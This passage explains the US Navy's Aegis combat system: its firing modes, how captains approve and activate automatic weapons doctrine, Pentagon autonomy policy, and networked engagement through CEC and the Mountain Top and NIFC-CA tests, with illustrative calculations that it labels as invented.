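Singer leaves out Manual and describes Semi-Automatic as the mode with the least autonomy. He ranks two modes as more automatic than Automatic Special, whereas Scharre describes Auto-Special as the most automatic mode. Both agree that people can intervene in every mode.

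The Navy may have changed the names or the settings between the versions of Aegis that Singer and Scharre learned about, but a change of names wouldn't explain why Singer omits Manual. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires manuals to describe a combat system's capabilities in manual, semiautomatic or automatic operation, so Manual is an ordinary mode in Navy documents and an odd one to leave out. Scharre's list is also better supported, because he watched a crew use each setting and names the officer who explained the list to him. It still depends on one officer and one visit, and the Navy chose what to show him.

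### Is "casualty" a firing mode?

Singer's casualty mode would be the most worrying mode if it existed as he describes it. Auto-Special fires only at tracks that meet conditions the ship has approved in advance. In Singer's short description, casualty mode has no such limit, and the computer is free to do whatever it calculates will best protect the ship.

In the Navy, however, a casualty is often equipment that has failed or been damaged. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* uses the word this way. It requires manuals to cover manual, semiautomatic and automatic pairing, in which the crew or the computers match a weapon to a threat, and, separately, pairing "under casualty conditions". A list of factors that can affect jamming and other electronic defenses also has separate entries for the automatic or semiautomatic mode and for combat system casualties, along with entries for bad weather and a reduced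 crew. Casualties, bad weather and a reduced crew are circumstances in which the ship has to fight, and a crew wouldn't select them as it selects a mode.

FAS's *MK 34 Gun Fire Control System*, a Navy school sheet about the five-inch gun on Aegis destroyers, describes a "casualty configuration" that the gun system enters when its main console or that console's computer fails. Sailors can then control the gun from a panel in the loader room below it. They receive the target data by voice and enter it by hand. So for the gun, casualty operation means more work for people and less for the computers, the reverse of what Singer describes.

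One argument supports Singer's version. If a hit killed or injured the watch in the CIC, or destroyed their consoles, the ship might survive only if its undamaged computers could keep firing without operators. Engineers could have provided a setting for that emergency and called it "casualty". Neither the specification nor the gun sheet rules this out, because the specification applies to Navy combat systems in general and the sheet covers only guns. An operator's manual for the Aegis missile system would be much better evidence.

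More likely, Singer, or whoever gave him the list, mistook a term for operating with broken equipment for the highest level of automation. If so, Auto-Special is the most automatic setting Aegis has, and the ship fires by itself only at tracks that meet conditions its officers have approved.

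## How does a captain decide how much to automate?

A captain decides much of what to automate before the ship sails, by approving a set of doctrine statements, and the rest at sea, by choosing when to switch them on. Captain Galluch, who spent years aboard Aegis ships, explained this procedure to Scharre. Other captains may do parts of it differently.

### From the review board to the captain

The ship's doctrine review board starts writing doctrine statements months before a deployment. Its members are the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis. They study intelligence assessments and the ship's expected missions and region, then recommend statements to the captain for approval. Two ships with the same software may sail with different rules, because a destroyer bound for the western Pacific has to prepare for Chinese missiles, while one bound for the Persian Gulf has to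 prepare for Iranian missiles.

Crews typically sort their doctrine statements into two groups. Non-saturation doctrine is for when the crew has time to evaluate each threat. Saturation doctrine is for a raid large enough to overwhelm the operators, and Galluch grouped his so that one button would activate all of it. Crews use Auto-Special, which fires unless a person intervenes, in such a raid, which he called a "kill or be killed" situation. Scharre doesn't say which settings the non-saturation group uses, but Semi-Auto and Auto SM would suit it, since both wait for a person.

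An invented pair of packages shows what the button might change:

| Track | Non-saturation package | Saturation package |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, silent, below 100 meters | Auto SM | Auto-Special |
| Fast, silent, 100 to 300 meters | Semi-Auto | Auto SM |
| Other suspected enemies | Manual | Semi-Auto |

In the earlier example of the friendly jet at 200 meters, the computer would still wait for a person before firing with either package. The crew also doesn't have to write or combine rules while missiles are on the way.

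After the ship arrives in its operating area, the crew first tests the weapons doctrine against real traffic there, with the Fire Inhibit Switch on red or its key removed. If the computer starts to engage a passing airliner, the board has to rewrite the doctrine statement.

A test in which no harmless aircraft meets the conditions for firing is reassuring but limited. Suppose 300 pass and none does. If 1 percent of harmless aircraft would meet the conditions, the chance of seeing none in 300 would still be about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰), so the test can't rule out rates below 1 percent with much confidence. It also covers only the aircraft that happened to fly past. These may not include a friendly jet with a broken transponder, and pilots in a war may fly lower and faster than they did during the test.

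Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate this power to the tactical action officer on watch, but must do so in writing, as part of the ship's official orders.

The written order matters most when the captain is asleep. Without the delegation, the tactical action officer can still order a missile fired by hand under the captain's authority, but has to reach the captain before activating the saturation package. The supersonic sea-skimmer from the earlier examples arrives 38 seconds after the radar first detects it. Delegating saves the time needed to reach the captain, but gives the decision to someone who probably has less experience. Galluch had served for eighteen years, including on three other Aegis ships, when he took command of *Ramage*.

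### Months with nothing active

Galluch said he was comfortable "driving around for months at a time with no active doctrine", as long as it was tested and ready. In his view, a ship should have weapons doctrine active only if the crew expects a fight. They can launch a missile by hand in under a minute and activate a prepared doctrine statement in seconds.

A small risk adds up over a long deployment. Suppose that one harmless track a week meets the conditions of an Auto-Special statement, and that the crew fails to stop the shot 2 percent of the time. Over 26 weeks, the chance of at least one wrongful shot is 41 percent (1 − 0.98²⁶). If a person has to approve each shot and wrongly approves one in a thousand of these, the chance is under 3 percent.

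Keeping doctrine off also delays the first shot, and how much that matters depends on the attacking missile. In the earlier comparison of firing modes, Auto-Special fired 5 seconds after detection. If activating it takes another 10 seconds, the ship still gets three attempts against the subsonic sea-skimmer. Against the supersonic one, the first intercept moves from 11 km to about 7.8 km from the ship, and the second attempt comes too late. Even a two-second delay would be enough to lose that second attempt.

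So Galluch's practice works best if the crew has a reason, such as an intelligence report or an attack on another ship, to activate the doctrine before a missile crosses the horizon. A captain within range of an enemy that could fire supersonic missiles without warning has a stronger case for leaving some automatic doctrine on. Galluch's exception for a ship that expects to fight would allow this.

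### What the captain has to weigh

A short warning time is the clearest reason to automate, but it isn't enough by itself. Against the subsonic missile, Semi-Auto gave the ship as many attempts to shoot it down as Auto-Special. Automatic firing is worth the risk only if the seconds it saves allow another attempt or free the crew to deal with another target.

The number of incoming missiles and the crew's workload both matter because either can cause the crew to miss a threat. Galluch thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. But the watch he described has only ten or twelve people, who might be directing fighters, firing guns at patrol boats and launching a helicopter when cruise missiles arrive from several directions. "You can miss things coming in," he told Scharre. A busy enough crew may therefore need automation even against a fairly small attack.

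Unfortunately, a crew too busy to approve good shots is also worse at supervising the automation, because the same people have to notice when it takes a bad one.

Civil and friendly air traffic affects what share of the tracks that meet a doctrine statement's conditions are hostile. Suppose 1,000 harmless aircraft pass while the ship faces five missiles. If all five missiles and 1 percent of the aircraft meet the conditions, only a third of the 15 matching tracks are hostile. A better statement that admits all five missiles but only 0.2 percent of the aircraft would produce seven matching tracks, 71 percent of them hostile. Reliable identification can therefore make up for heavy air traffic, at least if the evidence is good enough to tell the aircraft from the missiles.

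The rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may use its weapons, set an outer limit on automation. US ships may generally defend themselves against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Speed, height and course are only indirect evidence of intent, especially in peacetime, when foreign military aircraft often fly near American ships without attacking. A peacetime captain will therefore usually want a person to judge intent. In open war, the rules may allow the ship to treat a wider class of unidentified tracks as hostile, which makes it easier to write a doctrine statement that covers them.

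A ship's limited supply of missiles is a reason to keep the conditions for automatic fire narrow. If the system fires two SM-2s at every track that meets a statement's conditions, and twenty cheap drones meet them, the ship uses forty missiles and empties 42 percent of a later destroyer's 96 launch cells. It may then have to leave the area to reload. A minimum speed in the Auto-Special statement would leave slow drones to the crew, who could wait and use the gun.

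### When does automatic fire pay?

A simple calculation can combine several of these considerations. All its error rates are invented.

Let q be the chance that a qualifying track is hostile, L the loss if an attacker gets through, and W the loss if the ship shoots down something harmless. Suppose that when a person must approve each shot, 10 percent of attackers get through and the ship fires on 0.1 percent of harmless tracks. Suppose also that with automatic firing, 4 percent of attackers get through and the ship fires on 2 percent of harmless tracks, because the crew stops it from firing on the rest.

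The expected loss per qualifying track is

with approval: 0.10 × q × L + 0.001 × (1 − q) × W

with automatic firing: 0.04 × q × L + 0.02 × (1 − q) × W

Automatic firing saves 0.06 × q × L in leakers and costs 0.019 × (1 − q) × W in wrongful shots. The saving is larger than the cost when

q > 0.019W / (0.06L + 0.019W)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.019 ÷ 0.079, or about 24 percent. Automatic firing would then be the better choice even if three out of four qualifying tracks were harmless, provided the crew actually stopped 98 percent of the mistaken shots.

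The threshold moves with the stakes:

| Loss from a wrongful shot, compared with a leaker | Automatic firing pays when q exceeds |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 3% |
| Half | 14% |
| Equal | 24% |
| Twice | 39% |
| Five times | 61% |
| Ten times | 76% |

Counting only deaths gives a rough idea of these ratios. An Iraqi attack killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987. If a leaker kills that many and the harmless tracks are all fighters with two people aboard, the threshold is under 2 percent. If they are all airliners carrying 290 people, the number who died when *Vincennes* shot one down, the threshold is 71 percent. If only one harmless qualifying track in twenty is such an airliner and the rest are fighters, it is still 12 percent. A few airliners can dominate the decision, so it is worth writing the statement to exclude them by IFF reply or height.

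Mistakes can do harm beyond the deaths they cause. A hit on an escort could leave a carrier with thousands of people aboard less protected, and shooting down a neutral country's aircraft could widen a war. A captain who gives these consequences more weight will arrive at a different threshold, even with the same error rates.

The error rates matter as much as the stakes. The next table keeps the losses equal:

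| Situation | Leakers: approval / automatic | Wrongful shots: approval / automatic | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% / 4% | 0.1% / 2% | 24% |
| A few slow attackers | 10% / 9% | 0.1% / 2% | 66% |
| Saturation raid | 40% / 4% | 0.1% / 2% | 5% |
| Stricter statement | 10% / 5% | 0.1% / 1% | 15% |
| Crew misses one mistake in five | 10% / 4% | 0.1% / 20% | 77% |

The difference between 66 and 5 percent is a good reason to have separate packages. A raid also tends to raise q, because more of the fast objects approaching the ship are missiles. But the last row is a concern for a captain who expects a saturated crew to catch the computer's mistakes. If a raid raises leakers under approval to 40 percent and leaves one mistake in five uncorrected, the threshold is about 36 percent.

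Estimating q is harder than doing the sum. In Ralston's invented example, reducing the friendly share of the traffic from 99 to 90 percent raised the chance that an unidentified aircraft was hostile from 7 to 45 percent, past the 24 percent threshold. A captain who misjudges how much of the traffic is hostile could easily choose the wrong setting, even with an accurate radar and well-written rules.

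### What US policy says

The main Pentagon policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Defense Department first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023, saying its core was unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

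The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action. It is operator-supervised if operators can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. By these definitions, Aegis is semi-autonomous when a person must choose the target and fire, and operator-supervised when it uses Auto-Special.

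Most new autonomous weapons need a special review by senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that some leaders treated this review as a barrier to building such weapons at all, and describes the 2023 update as an attempt to clarify the policy. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from the review if they attack materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) in local defense of an installation or vessel with people aboard, to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks".

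A destroyer using Auto-Special against missiles aimed at itself fits this exemption closely. The fit is less clear when the destroyer defends a carrier many miles away, because the wording refers to local, onboard defense. A crewed aircraft is also hard to classify as a materiel target. A new weapon that fell outside the exemption would need the review but wouldn't be prohibited. The exemption concerns approval of the system, so a captain can't rely on it to show that a particular doctrine statement is wise or that the rules of engagement allow it.

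On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days to update the directive, with yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update must account for rapidly changing AI and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum doesn't specify whether the exemption for ship defense should change.

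The deadline was September 3, 2026. On September 16, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the department's requirement. News coverage up to early December mentions no published revision. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without announcing it. The 2023 text is the latest public version available for classifying Aegis.

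Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. That would suit Aegis, whose settings fit the existing categories reasonably well. Congress may also intervene, since a Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. But the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, which often includes such rules, stalled in July, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that this year's bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027.

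The Pentagon has also revised its separate guidance on choosing targets. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the April 2026 revision envisions moving from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Aegis has long offered a narrow form of the second arrangement, against tracks that meet conditions set by the crew. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That is consistent with Auto-Special only if the official didn't count Aegis as AI. This is possible, since doctrine statements don't involve machine learning.

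### Does the captain's intent reach the missile?

The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't specify when someone must exercise it. The Aegis community holds that the captain can do so in advance. Scharre describes doctrine as embodying the captain's intent, and Galluch said the goal was always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon", even if the computer determines when it fires.

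Scharre supports this by comparing Aegis with Patriot, the Army's air defense missile, which shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Patriot crews could choose among a few modes, but others had written the rules for those modes years earlier. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision in the first of those shootdowns. An Aegis captain is far more senior and knows the rules much better, having approved them, had the crew test them in local conditions and decided when to activate them.

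William Kennedy, who worked on nuclear missile submarines and reactor safety, gave Scharre a reason to doubt that this is enough. He said automation may be more reliable than people in emergencies its designers can study beforehand, but people are needed for events nobody planned for. A doctrine statement relies on advance planning, because the review board writes it months before anyone knows what will be in the sky when the system acts on it.

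The captain intends to destroy missiles that are attacking the ship, but the computer checks only the doctrine statement's conditions, and the friendly jet with the broken transponder meets those too. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has said that people need confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to the Associated Press article *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Firing on the jet would fail that standard because the captain didn't intend it.

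A defender of the Aegis procedure can argue that the captain's judgment isn't really months old, because the captain reviews the situation before activating the doctrine and can leave it off if the rules don't suit. This review helps when the whole situation has changed, for instance because a new airline route now crosses the area. It helps less with one unusual track, such as a jet whose transponder fails ten minutes after the captain activates the doctrine.

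Testing can't find every such case in advance. The Army had more than sixty Patriot batteries in the 2003 war, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in its opening phase, so Scharre estimates that they could have encountered each other millions of times. With that many possible encounters, even a very unlikely combination of faults may happen. Patriot shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 for different reasons, which suggests that fixing one fault wouldn't necessarily have prevented the next accident.

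The threshold calculation has the same weakness, because it uses average error rates. Suppose 95 percent of harmless qualifying tracks appear in circumstances the board foresaw and 5 percent in circumstances it didn't. The invented figures below give nearly the same averages as the starting example, with the leaker rates and equal losses unchanged:

| Circumstances | Wrongful shots with approval | Wrongful shots with automatic firing | Threshold |
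|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | 0.05% | 0.5% | 7% |
| Unforeseen | 1% | 30% | 83% |

If half the qualifying tracks are hostile, automatic firing is the right choice only in the foreseen circumstances. The captain has to choose without knowing for certain whether the ship is in them.

Requiring approval doesn't automatically solve this. Anna Mysyshyn, a researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Military Times reports. She was talking about AI in targeting generally, but the point applies to an officer who has four seconds to approve a shot and only the computer's label to go on. The captain and the board had weeks to think about the rule but couldn't see the track, and the officer who can see it may have no time to think.

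Doctrine can make a mistake easier to investigate. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked the same hearing to consider whether a system relies on statistical inference and whether investigators can later audit its decisions. A doctrine statement has fixed conditions, so investigators with a complete record of the track could establish which conditions the track met and who activated the statement. It might be much harder to trace why the track was misidentified, particularly if machine learning helped process the radar signals.

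The claim about the captain's intent therefore supports holding the captain responsible more strongly than it supports trusting each shot. The captain chose the rule and decided to run it, so can fairly be held responsible for the result, even one nobody wanted. A captain can make such a result less likely by keeping Auto-Special statements narrow and switching them off as soon as the raid ends.

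## Can one ship fire on what another ship sees?

Yes, in June 1994 a US Navy cruiser fired at a drone using only another cruiser's radar data, and Aegis ships have since hit low-flying drones beyond their own radar horizon with help from sensors elsewhere. The main reason to do this is that the curve of the earth hides low targets from a ship's radar. In the earlier examples, a ship can't detect a sea-skimming missile until the missile is about 26 km away, but an aircraft or another ship may have been tracking it for minutes. To fire using that track, ships need a more precise network than the ones they normally use to exchange tracks. A captain who does so may be firing at something that none of the ship's own sensors has detected.

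### Why ordinary data links fall short

On Link 16 and the older Link 11, the ships agree on which of them has the best track of each object, and only that ship reports it. *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (Bath, 2002) calls this track selection and notes that it needs very little radio capacity. It works well enough for showing every ship roughly where objects are, but guiding a missile is harder.

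One problem is delay. Bath considers a radar that measures a target every 2 seconds but sends its data over a link that updates each track only every 12 seconds. The receiving ship may then have to predict the target's position up to 14 seconds ahead. If the target starts a 2 g turn right after the last measurement, a straight-line prediction is off by about 40 meters after 2 seconds and by about 1.9 km after 14 seconds.

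Messages also go missing, and Bath estimates that a network can lose only about 0.1 to 1 percent of them before the radios start to limit tracking quality. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) reports that Link 11 was reliably connected only 61 percent of the time on average across 20 battle group operations. Sending the same data on several frequencies raised this to 97 percent, which still left many gaps for fire control.

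Finally, the ships have to agree on where they are. In the 1980s they knew their own positions only to within a few miles, and their rotating radars were often out of line with north. A one-degree error shifts the reported position of an object 100 km away by about 1.7 km, so two ships tracking one aircraft could easily report it as two.

Link 11 also had an awkward rule for choosing which ship reported an object. The first ship to report it kept reporting it until another ship's rating was two levels higher, and the ratings didn't reflect the radar's accuracy. So an Aegis ship that detected an aircraft second often couldn't report it, even though it had the better track. APL's remedy let crews cap the ratings of the weaker radars.

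### One track from many radars

The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which APL conceived in the 1970s, shares each radar's measurements instead of a finished track. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, it works roughly like this:

1. Once a radar has at least a tentative track, CEC sends each new measurement (distance, bearing and elevation) to the other units, together with any IFF replies.
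2. Each unit's CEC computer compares objects that several radars are tracking, works out how far the ships' positions and radars are out of line, and converts everything to its own coordinates. The Navy calls this alignment gridlock.
3. The computer combines the measurements into one composite track and gives the most accurate ones the most weight.
4. The ship's combat system receives the result in much the same form as data from its own radar.

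Every unit does the same calculation with the same measurements, so they should all end up with the same track under the same number.

CEC also needs a better radio. Its antenna points a narrow beam at one other unit at a time, and the pairs change many times a minute on a timetable that every unit calculates for itself. Cesium clocks keep the units synchronized. If one path fails, all the units revise the timetable and relay the data around the gap. This design makes the network hard to jam, but the first shipboard sets weighed about 9,000 pounds, and the Navy needed one under 550 pounds for its E-2C radar aircraft. According to a 2018 reprint of an article by Bath (2002), more than 140 ships, aircraft and Marine Corps land units have CEC.

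Suppose two ships look at the same low-flying missile every 2 seconds, and a computer drops a track after three misses in a row. Reflections from the sea sometimes cancel the echo, at different moments for ships in different places.

| Seconds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship A | hit | hit | – | – | – | – | hit | hit | – | hit |
| Ship B | hit | – | hit | – | hit | – | – | – | – | hit |
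| Combined | hit | hit | hit | – | hit | – | hit | hit | – | hit |

Alone, ship A would drop the track at 8 seconds and ship B at 14. Together they never miss twice in a row, and the longest gap between measurements falls from 10 seconds to 4. For the same 2 g turn, the shorter gap cuts the worst prediction error from almost a kilometer to about 160 meters.

Viewing a target from two ships also gives a more precise position. Bath says a modern radar can measure distance to about 20 feet (6 meters), but no antenna that fits on a ship can measure direction nearly as well. In the earlier guidance example, the sideways error at 100 km was almost 90 meters. A second ship viewing the target at a right angle to the first would measure that sideways position as a distance, so combining the two ships' measurements could reduce the error to about 6 meters.

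All of this depends on good gridlock. If alignment errors stay larger than the uncertainty of the track, and the radars rarely miss the target, Bath prefers letting each radar build its own track first and matching the tracks afterwards.

### Three ways to use another unit's data

| Method | Whose data supports the launch? | Whose data supports the guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Cueing | The firing ship's, after another unit shows its radar where to look | The firing ship's |
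| Launch on remote | Another unit's | The firing ship's, at least by the end |
| Engage on remote | Another unit's | Another unit's |

Cueing is the smallest step toward firing on what another ship sees. A radar searching empty sky has to ignore weak echoes to avoid producing too many false tracks. If another unit supplies a precise position, SPY-1 can direct a single full-power look at that spot and accept a weaker echo. The ship still fires on its own track, but earlier than it could without the cue.

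The Navy used a form of launch on remote in the 1980s, even with Link 11. Ships with an upgraded Terrier weapon system waited far ahead of the carrier, mostly with their radars off, to ambush Soviet bombers with long-range Standard Missiles. Lee and colleagues describe how such a ship would launch and steer its missile using a track from another ship, typically an Aegis cruiser, and switch on its own fire-control radar only for the final homing. This was easier against a high-altitude bomber, which the firing ship could find with its own radar at the end, than it would have been against a sea-skimmer hidden below the horizon.

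With engage on remote, the firing ship may never detect the target. It still sends the corrections to its own missile, but it calculates them from another platform's measurements. The SM-2 also needs an illuminator with a clear line of sight to the target, which the firing ship can't provide if the target is below its horizon. In that case, either another platform has to illuminate the target, an arrangement the Navy calls forward pass, or the missile has to carry its own radar.

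### From a prototype to Mountain Top

APL first tested a CEC prototype at sea in 1990, and the Navy made CEC an acquisition program in 1992. The first large test, in 1994, used the carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, two Aegis cruisers, an older missile destroyer and an amphibious ship. Off Virginia, all the ships built the same air picture in dense civil traffic and under heavy jamming. In June they went to a range near Puerto Rico to fire at drones, most of which dropped to sea-skimming height.

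The testers deliberately made the first engagement on remote data easy by flying the drone high. They kept the firing cruiser from reporting its own measurements, so it had to depend on the other cruiser's. Harder shots followed, and according to APL's account the missiles came within lethal distance "in almost all cases", which implies at least one failure.

The aim of the next trial was to hit a drone beyond the firing ship's horizon, which neither cruiser could have done with an SM-2 and its own illuminators. Zinger and Krill describe the trial in detail in *Mountain Top*. The available fire-control radar and illuminator were too heavy for an aircraft, so engineers put them on a mountain in Kauai, Hawaii, 3,800 feet (about 1,160 meters) above the sea. By the earlier horizon formula, a radar at that height has a clear line of sight to a missile 5 meters above the water up to about 149 km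 away, compared with 25.7 km for the example ship.

In January and February 1996 the cruiser *Lake Erie* fired at three low-flying drones, one at a time. Each time, a search radar on the mountain detected the drone, the cruiser ordered the engagement, and CEC directed the fire-control radar there to the target. The cruiser launched an SM-2 and guided it with data from the mountain until the illuminator there took over for the final homing. All three missiles intercepted their targets well beyond the ship's horizon, and the first scored a direct hit.

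The third shot nearly failed because the fire-control radar couldn't find the drone when the ship ordered the engagement. Reflections from the sea were canceling the drone's echo at that distance. CEC reported to the ship that it had no suitable data, and the operator ordered the engagement again. By then the drone had flown out of the area where its echo faded. Engineers had predicted the fade, and nobody was in danger. In combat, a missile flying at 300 meters per second would come 3 km closer with every 10 seconds of delay.

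A system that worked only 37 percent of the time would still succeed three times out of three in about one trial in twenty, so the result is not conclusive. The team had also prepared for 30 months, modified the missile to cope with the extra sea clutter, and rehearsed with drones on the planned flight paths. The trial did prove that the method was physically possible, which was its purpose.

More cruisers joined for a second round against higher-flying drones. In that round, two ships fired at the same time using a third ship's data, and one ship hit two drones using another ship's data. Zinger and Krill count five successful firings on remote data in all.

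Getting CEC into the fleet was harder. In 1998 the Navy found that CEC and new combat system software didn't work together reliably, so the cruisers *Hue City* and *Vicksburg* missed a deployment. *Detection Systems Information Fusion* (2005) gives 1998 as the year CEC entered service, but the operational evaluation planned for that year slipped to 2001. The 2001 test program included a four-hour stress test in which 11 units held 800 to 1,000 tracks across an area of 700 by 800 nautical miles. Grant (2002) reports in *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* that the Navy's testers judged the ship version operationally effective and suitable. Grant had managed the CEC program at APL, but the testers were outside the laboratory, so their verdict is stronger evidence than APL's own descriptions.

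### Replacing the mountain with an aircraft

Naval Integrated Fire Control-Counter Air (NIFC-CA) lets a carrier group use the Mountain Top idea at sea. An E-2D radar aircraft replaces the radar on the mountain, CEC carries the data, and the SM-6 has its own radar, so it doesn't need an illuminator near the target. An aircraft at 25,000 feet has a line of sight to a missile 5 meters above the sea from about 370 km away, though it may not be able to detect a small missile at that distance. NIFC-CA first deployed in 2015 with the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*'s group.

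The tests used several kinds of airborne sensor. In September 2012, at White Sands in New Mexico, a radar on an Army balloon tracked a drone imitating an anti-ship missile, and an SM-6 destroyed it using data sent over CEC. In June 2014 the destroyer *John Paul Jones* fired SM-6s in NIFC-CA trials, and the Navy called one of the shots the longest surface-to-air engagement in its history. In September 2016 a Marine Corps F-35B detected a drone beyond the horizon of an Aegis test site at White Sands, and the site shot it down with an SM-6.

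The F-35 test needed a separate ground station to pass the fighter's data to Aegis, so it didn't show that any F-35 could direct any destroyer's missiles. The Navy and its contractors also announce hits much more readily than misses. These shots show that the chain from aircraft to missile can work, but not how often it would.

### Remote shots at ballistic missiles

A distant sensor helps against ballistic missiles mainly by allowing an earlier launch. If it gives the ship three extra minutes, an interceptor averaging 3 km per second can travel another 540 km.

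A ship can also fire on data from a network other than CEC. Bath finds that sharing finished tracks is about as accurate as sharing measurements when an object is coasting outside the atmosphere, because the object can't turn. The Missile Defense Agency uses a separate command network, C2BMC, to connect its radars and satellites to Aegis. In April 2011 the destroyer *O'Kane* performed a "launch on remote", firing an SM-3 on data from a radar on Wake Island before its own radar had found the target.

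The first successful engage-on-remote intercept of this kind was Flight Test Integrated-03 (FTI-03), on December 10, 2018. The Aegis test site on land in Hawaii fired an SM-3 Block IIA, the largest version of the missile, and hit an intermediate-range target that a transport aircraft had released over the Pacific. Sensors on the ground, in the air and in space supplied the track. An earlier Block IIA shot from the same site had failed in January 2018 because of a fault in the missile's third stage, which better tracking data could not have corrected.

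FTM-44, on November 16, 2020, used a more difficult target, a missile representing an intercontinental ballistic missile. It flew from Kwajalein Atoll towards the ocean northeast of Hawaii, and the destroyer *John Finn* shot it down with an SM-3 Block IIA, again using remote data. Congress had required a test against this class of target by the end of 2020. The test is good evidence that such an intercept is possible, but it involved a single missile on a planned flight, so it provides very little evidence of how the system would perform in a real attack.

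### Whose decision is it?

In the 1994 and 1996 trials, the ship that fired also gave the order to engage. Navy Regulations describe a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship as absolute, so the captain who fires is the obvious person to hold responsible for the missile. Others may also have shaped the decision, since another captain is responsible for the radar that produced the track, and in a carrier group the force tactical action officer may have declared the track hostile.

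In APL's 1995 description of CEC, one designated ship can also enter identification and engagement doctrine for the whole network. A captain could then be relying on a rule that their own ship's doctrine review board never wrote or tested. This weakens the argument that doctrine expresses the captain's intent, unless the captains agreed on the shared rules beforehand.

The crew may not notice whose data they are using. The APL article describes remote engagement as "essentially transparent" to operators, and presents this as an advantage because they don't have to learn a new job. Operators can look up which sensors are contributing to a track, but they have to think to check. The captain of a "silent shooter", a ship that keeps its radar off so the enemy won't detect it, also can't compare the network's track with the ship's own radar without revealing the ship.

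#### Two ships, one target

A shared picture could make ships more likely to shoot at the same target, because they would all see the same missile at the top of the list. Suppose eight missiles attack two ships, and each ship has time to fire at four. Each pair of interceptors has a 91 percent chance of success, as in Calfee and Rowe's simulation. If the ships divide the targets between them, an average of 0.7 missiles get through. If both ships fire at the same four, the other four get through unopposed, and the second salvo at each target achieves almost nothing.

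CEC therefore sends every unit a report of each engagement. Under a rule called "first launch", which an operator can enable, the first ship to order an engagement reports it, and the other ship takes that target off its immediate list. The rule selects the quickest ship, which may not be the best placed. Lee and colleagues describe a separate planning aid that compares ships by their chance of a hit, time to intercept and current workload. Neither method helps if the computers mistakenly create two tracks for one missile, because each track then looks like a target that nobody has engaged.

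#### One error on every ship

Networking improves the estimate of a track's position much more than that of its identity, which crews often still have to infer. CEC shares that inference across the network but doesn't make it more reliable. *Cooperative Engagement Capability*, a Navy briefing (Alexander, 2018), lists "consistent identification" among the benefits, but ships can agree on a wrong identity, as the measures of a shared air picture showed earlier.

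Precise tracks help prevent one dangerous mistake. When a hostile and a friendly aircraft fly close together, a computer can swap their measurements, so that the track labeled "hostile" starts following the friendly one. A missile fired at that track then goes to the friendly aircraft instead of the enemy. Bath estimates that adding a fast fire-control radar's measurements to those of a slower airborne radar can make such swaps at least ten times rarer. But if CEC does make a swap, every ship that relies on the composite track has the same error.

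False tracks spread in the same way. One crew could easily tolerate two an hour, but if each of 11 units produces that many, every crew has to deal with 22. CEC therefore filters the measurements again. Grant warned in 2002 that data from lower-quality sensors and links could corrupt the composite picture unless engineers found better ways to combine it. A mismatch between CEC and IFF was among the problems on USS *Gettysburg* in 2024.

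A unit with a bad radar can disconnect from the network, which protects the other units, but they lose whatever only that radar could detect. It is difficult to work out first which unit is causing the problem when every screen shows the same picture.

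## How did Aegis come to shoot at ballistic missiles and a satellite?

The Navy adapted Aegis to shoot at ballistic missiles because Aegis ships already had a powerful radar, fast computers and launch cells that could hold a longer-range missile. CSIS traces the effort to a 1991 Pentagon paper, written the year Iraq fired Scud missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. In 2005 the cruiser *Lake Erie* became the first ship with software for shooting at ballistic missiles, and in 2008 it destroyed a satellite. Since 2024, Aegis destroyers have fired at Iranian ballistic missiles in combat.

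### What had to change

A ballistic missile burns its motors for a few minutes at most and then coasts. If it flies as far as its speed allows, and if air resistance and the curve of the earth are ignored, two simple rules describe its path:

peak height = range ÷ 4

flight time = √(2 × range ÷ g)

where g is 9.8 meters per second squared. A missile with a range of 1,000 km, roughly the distance from western Iran to Israel, climbs to 250 km and lands after about 450 seconds. For about 350 of those seconds it is above 100 km, where there is almost no air. A missile with a range of 300 km peaks at only 75 km, too low for an interceptor designed to work in space. The Navy therefore started two programs in the 1990s, one for each region.

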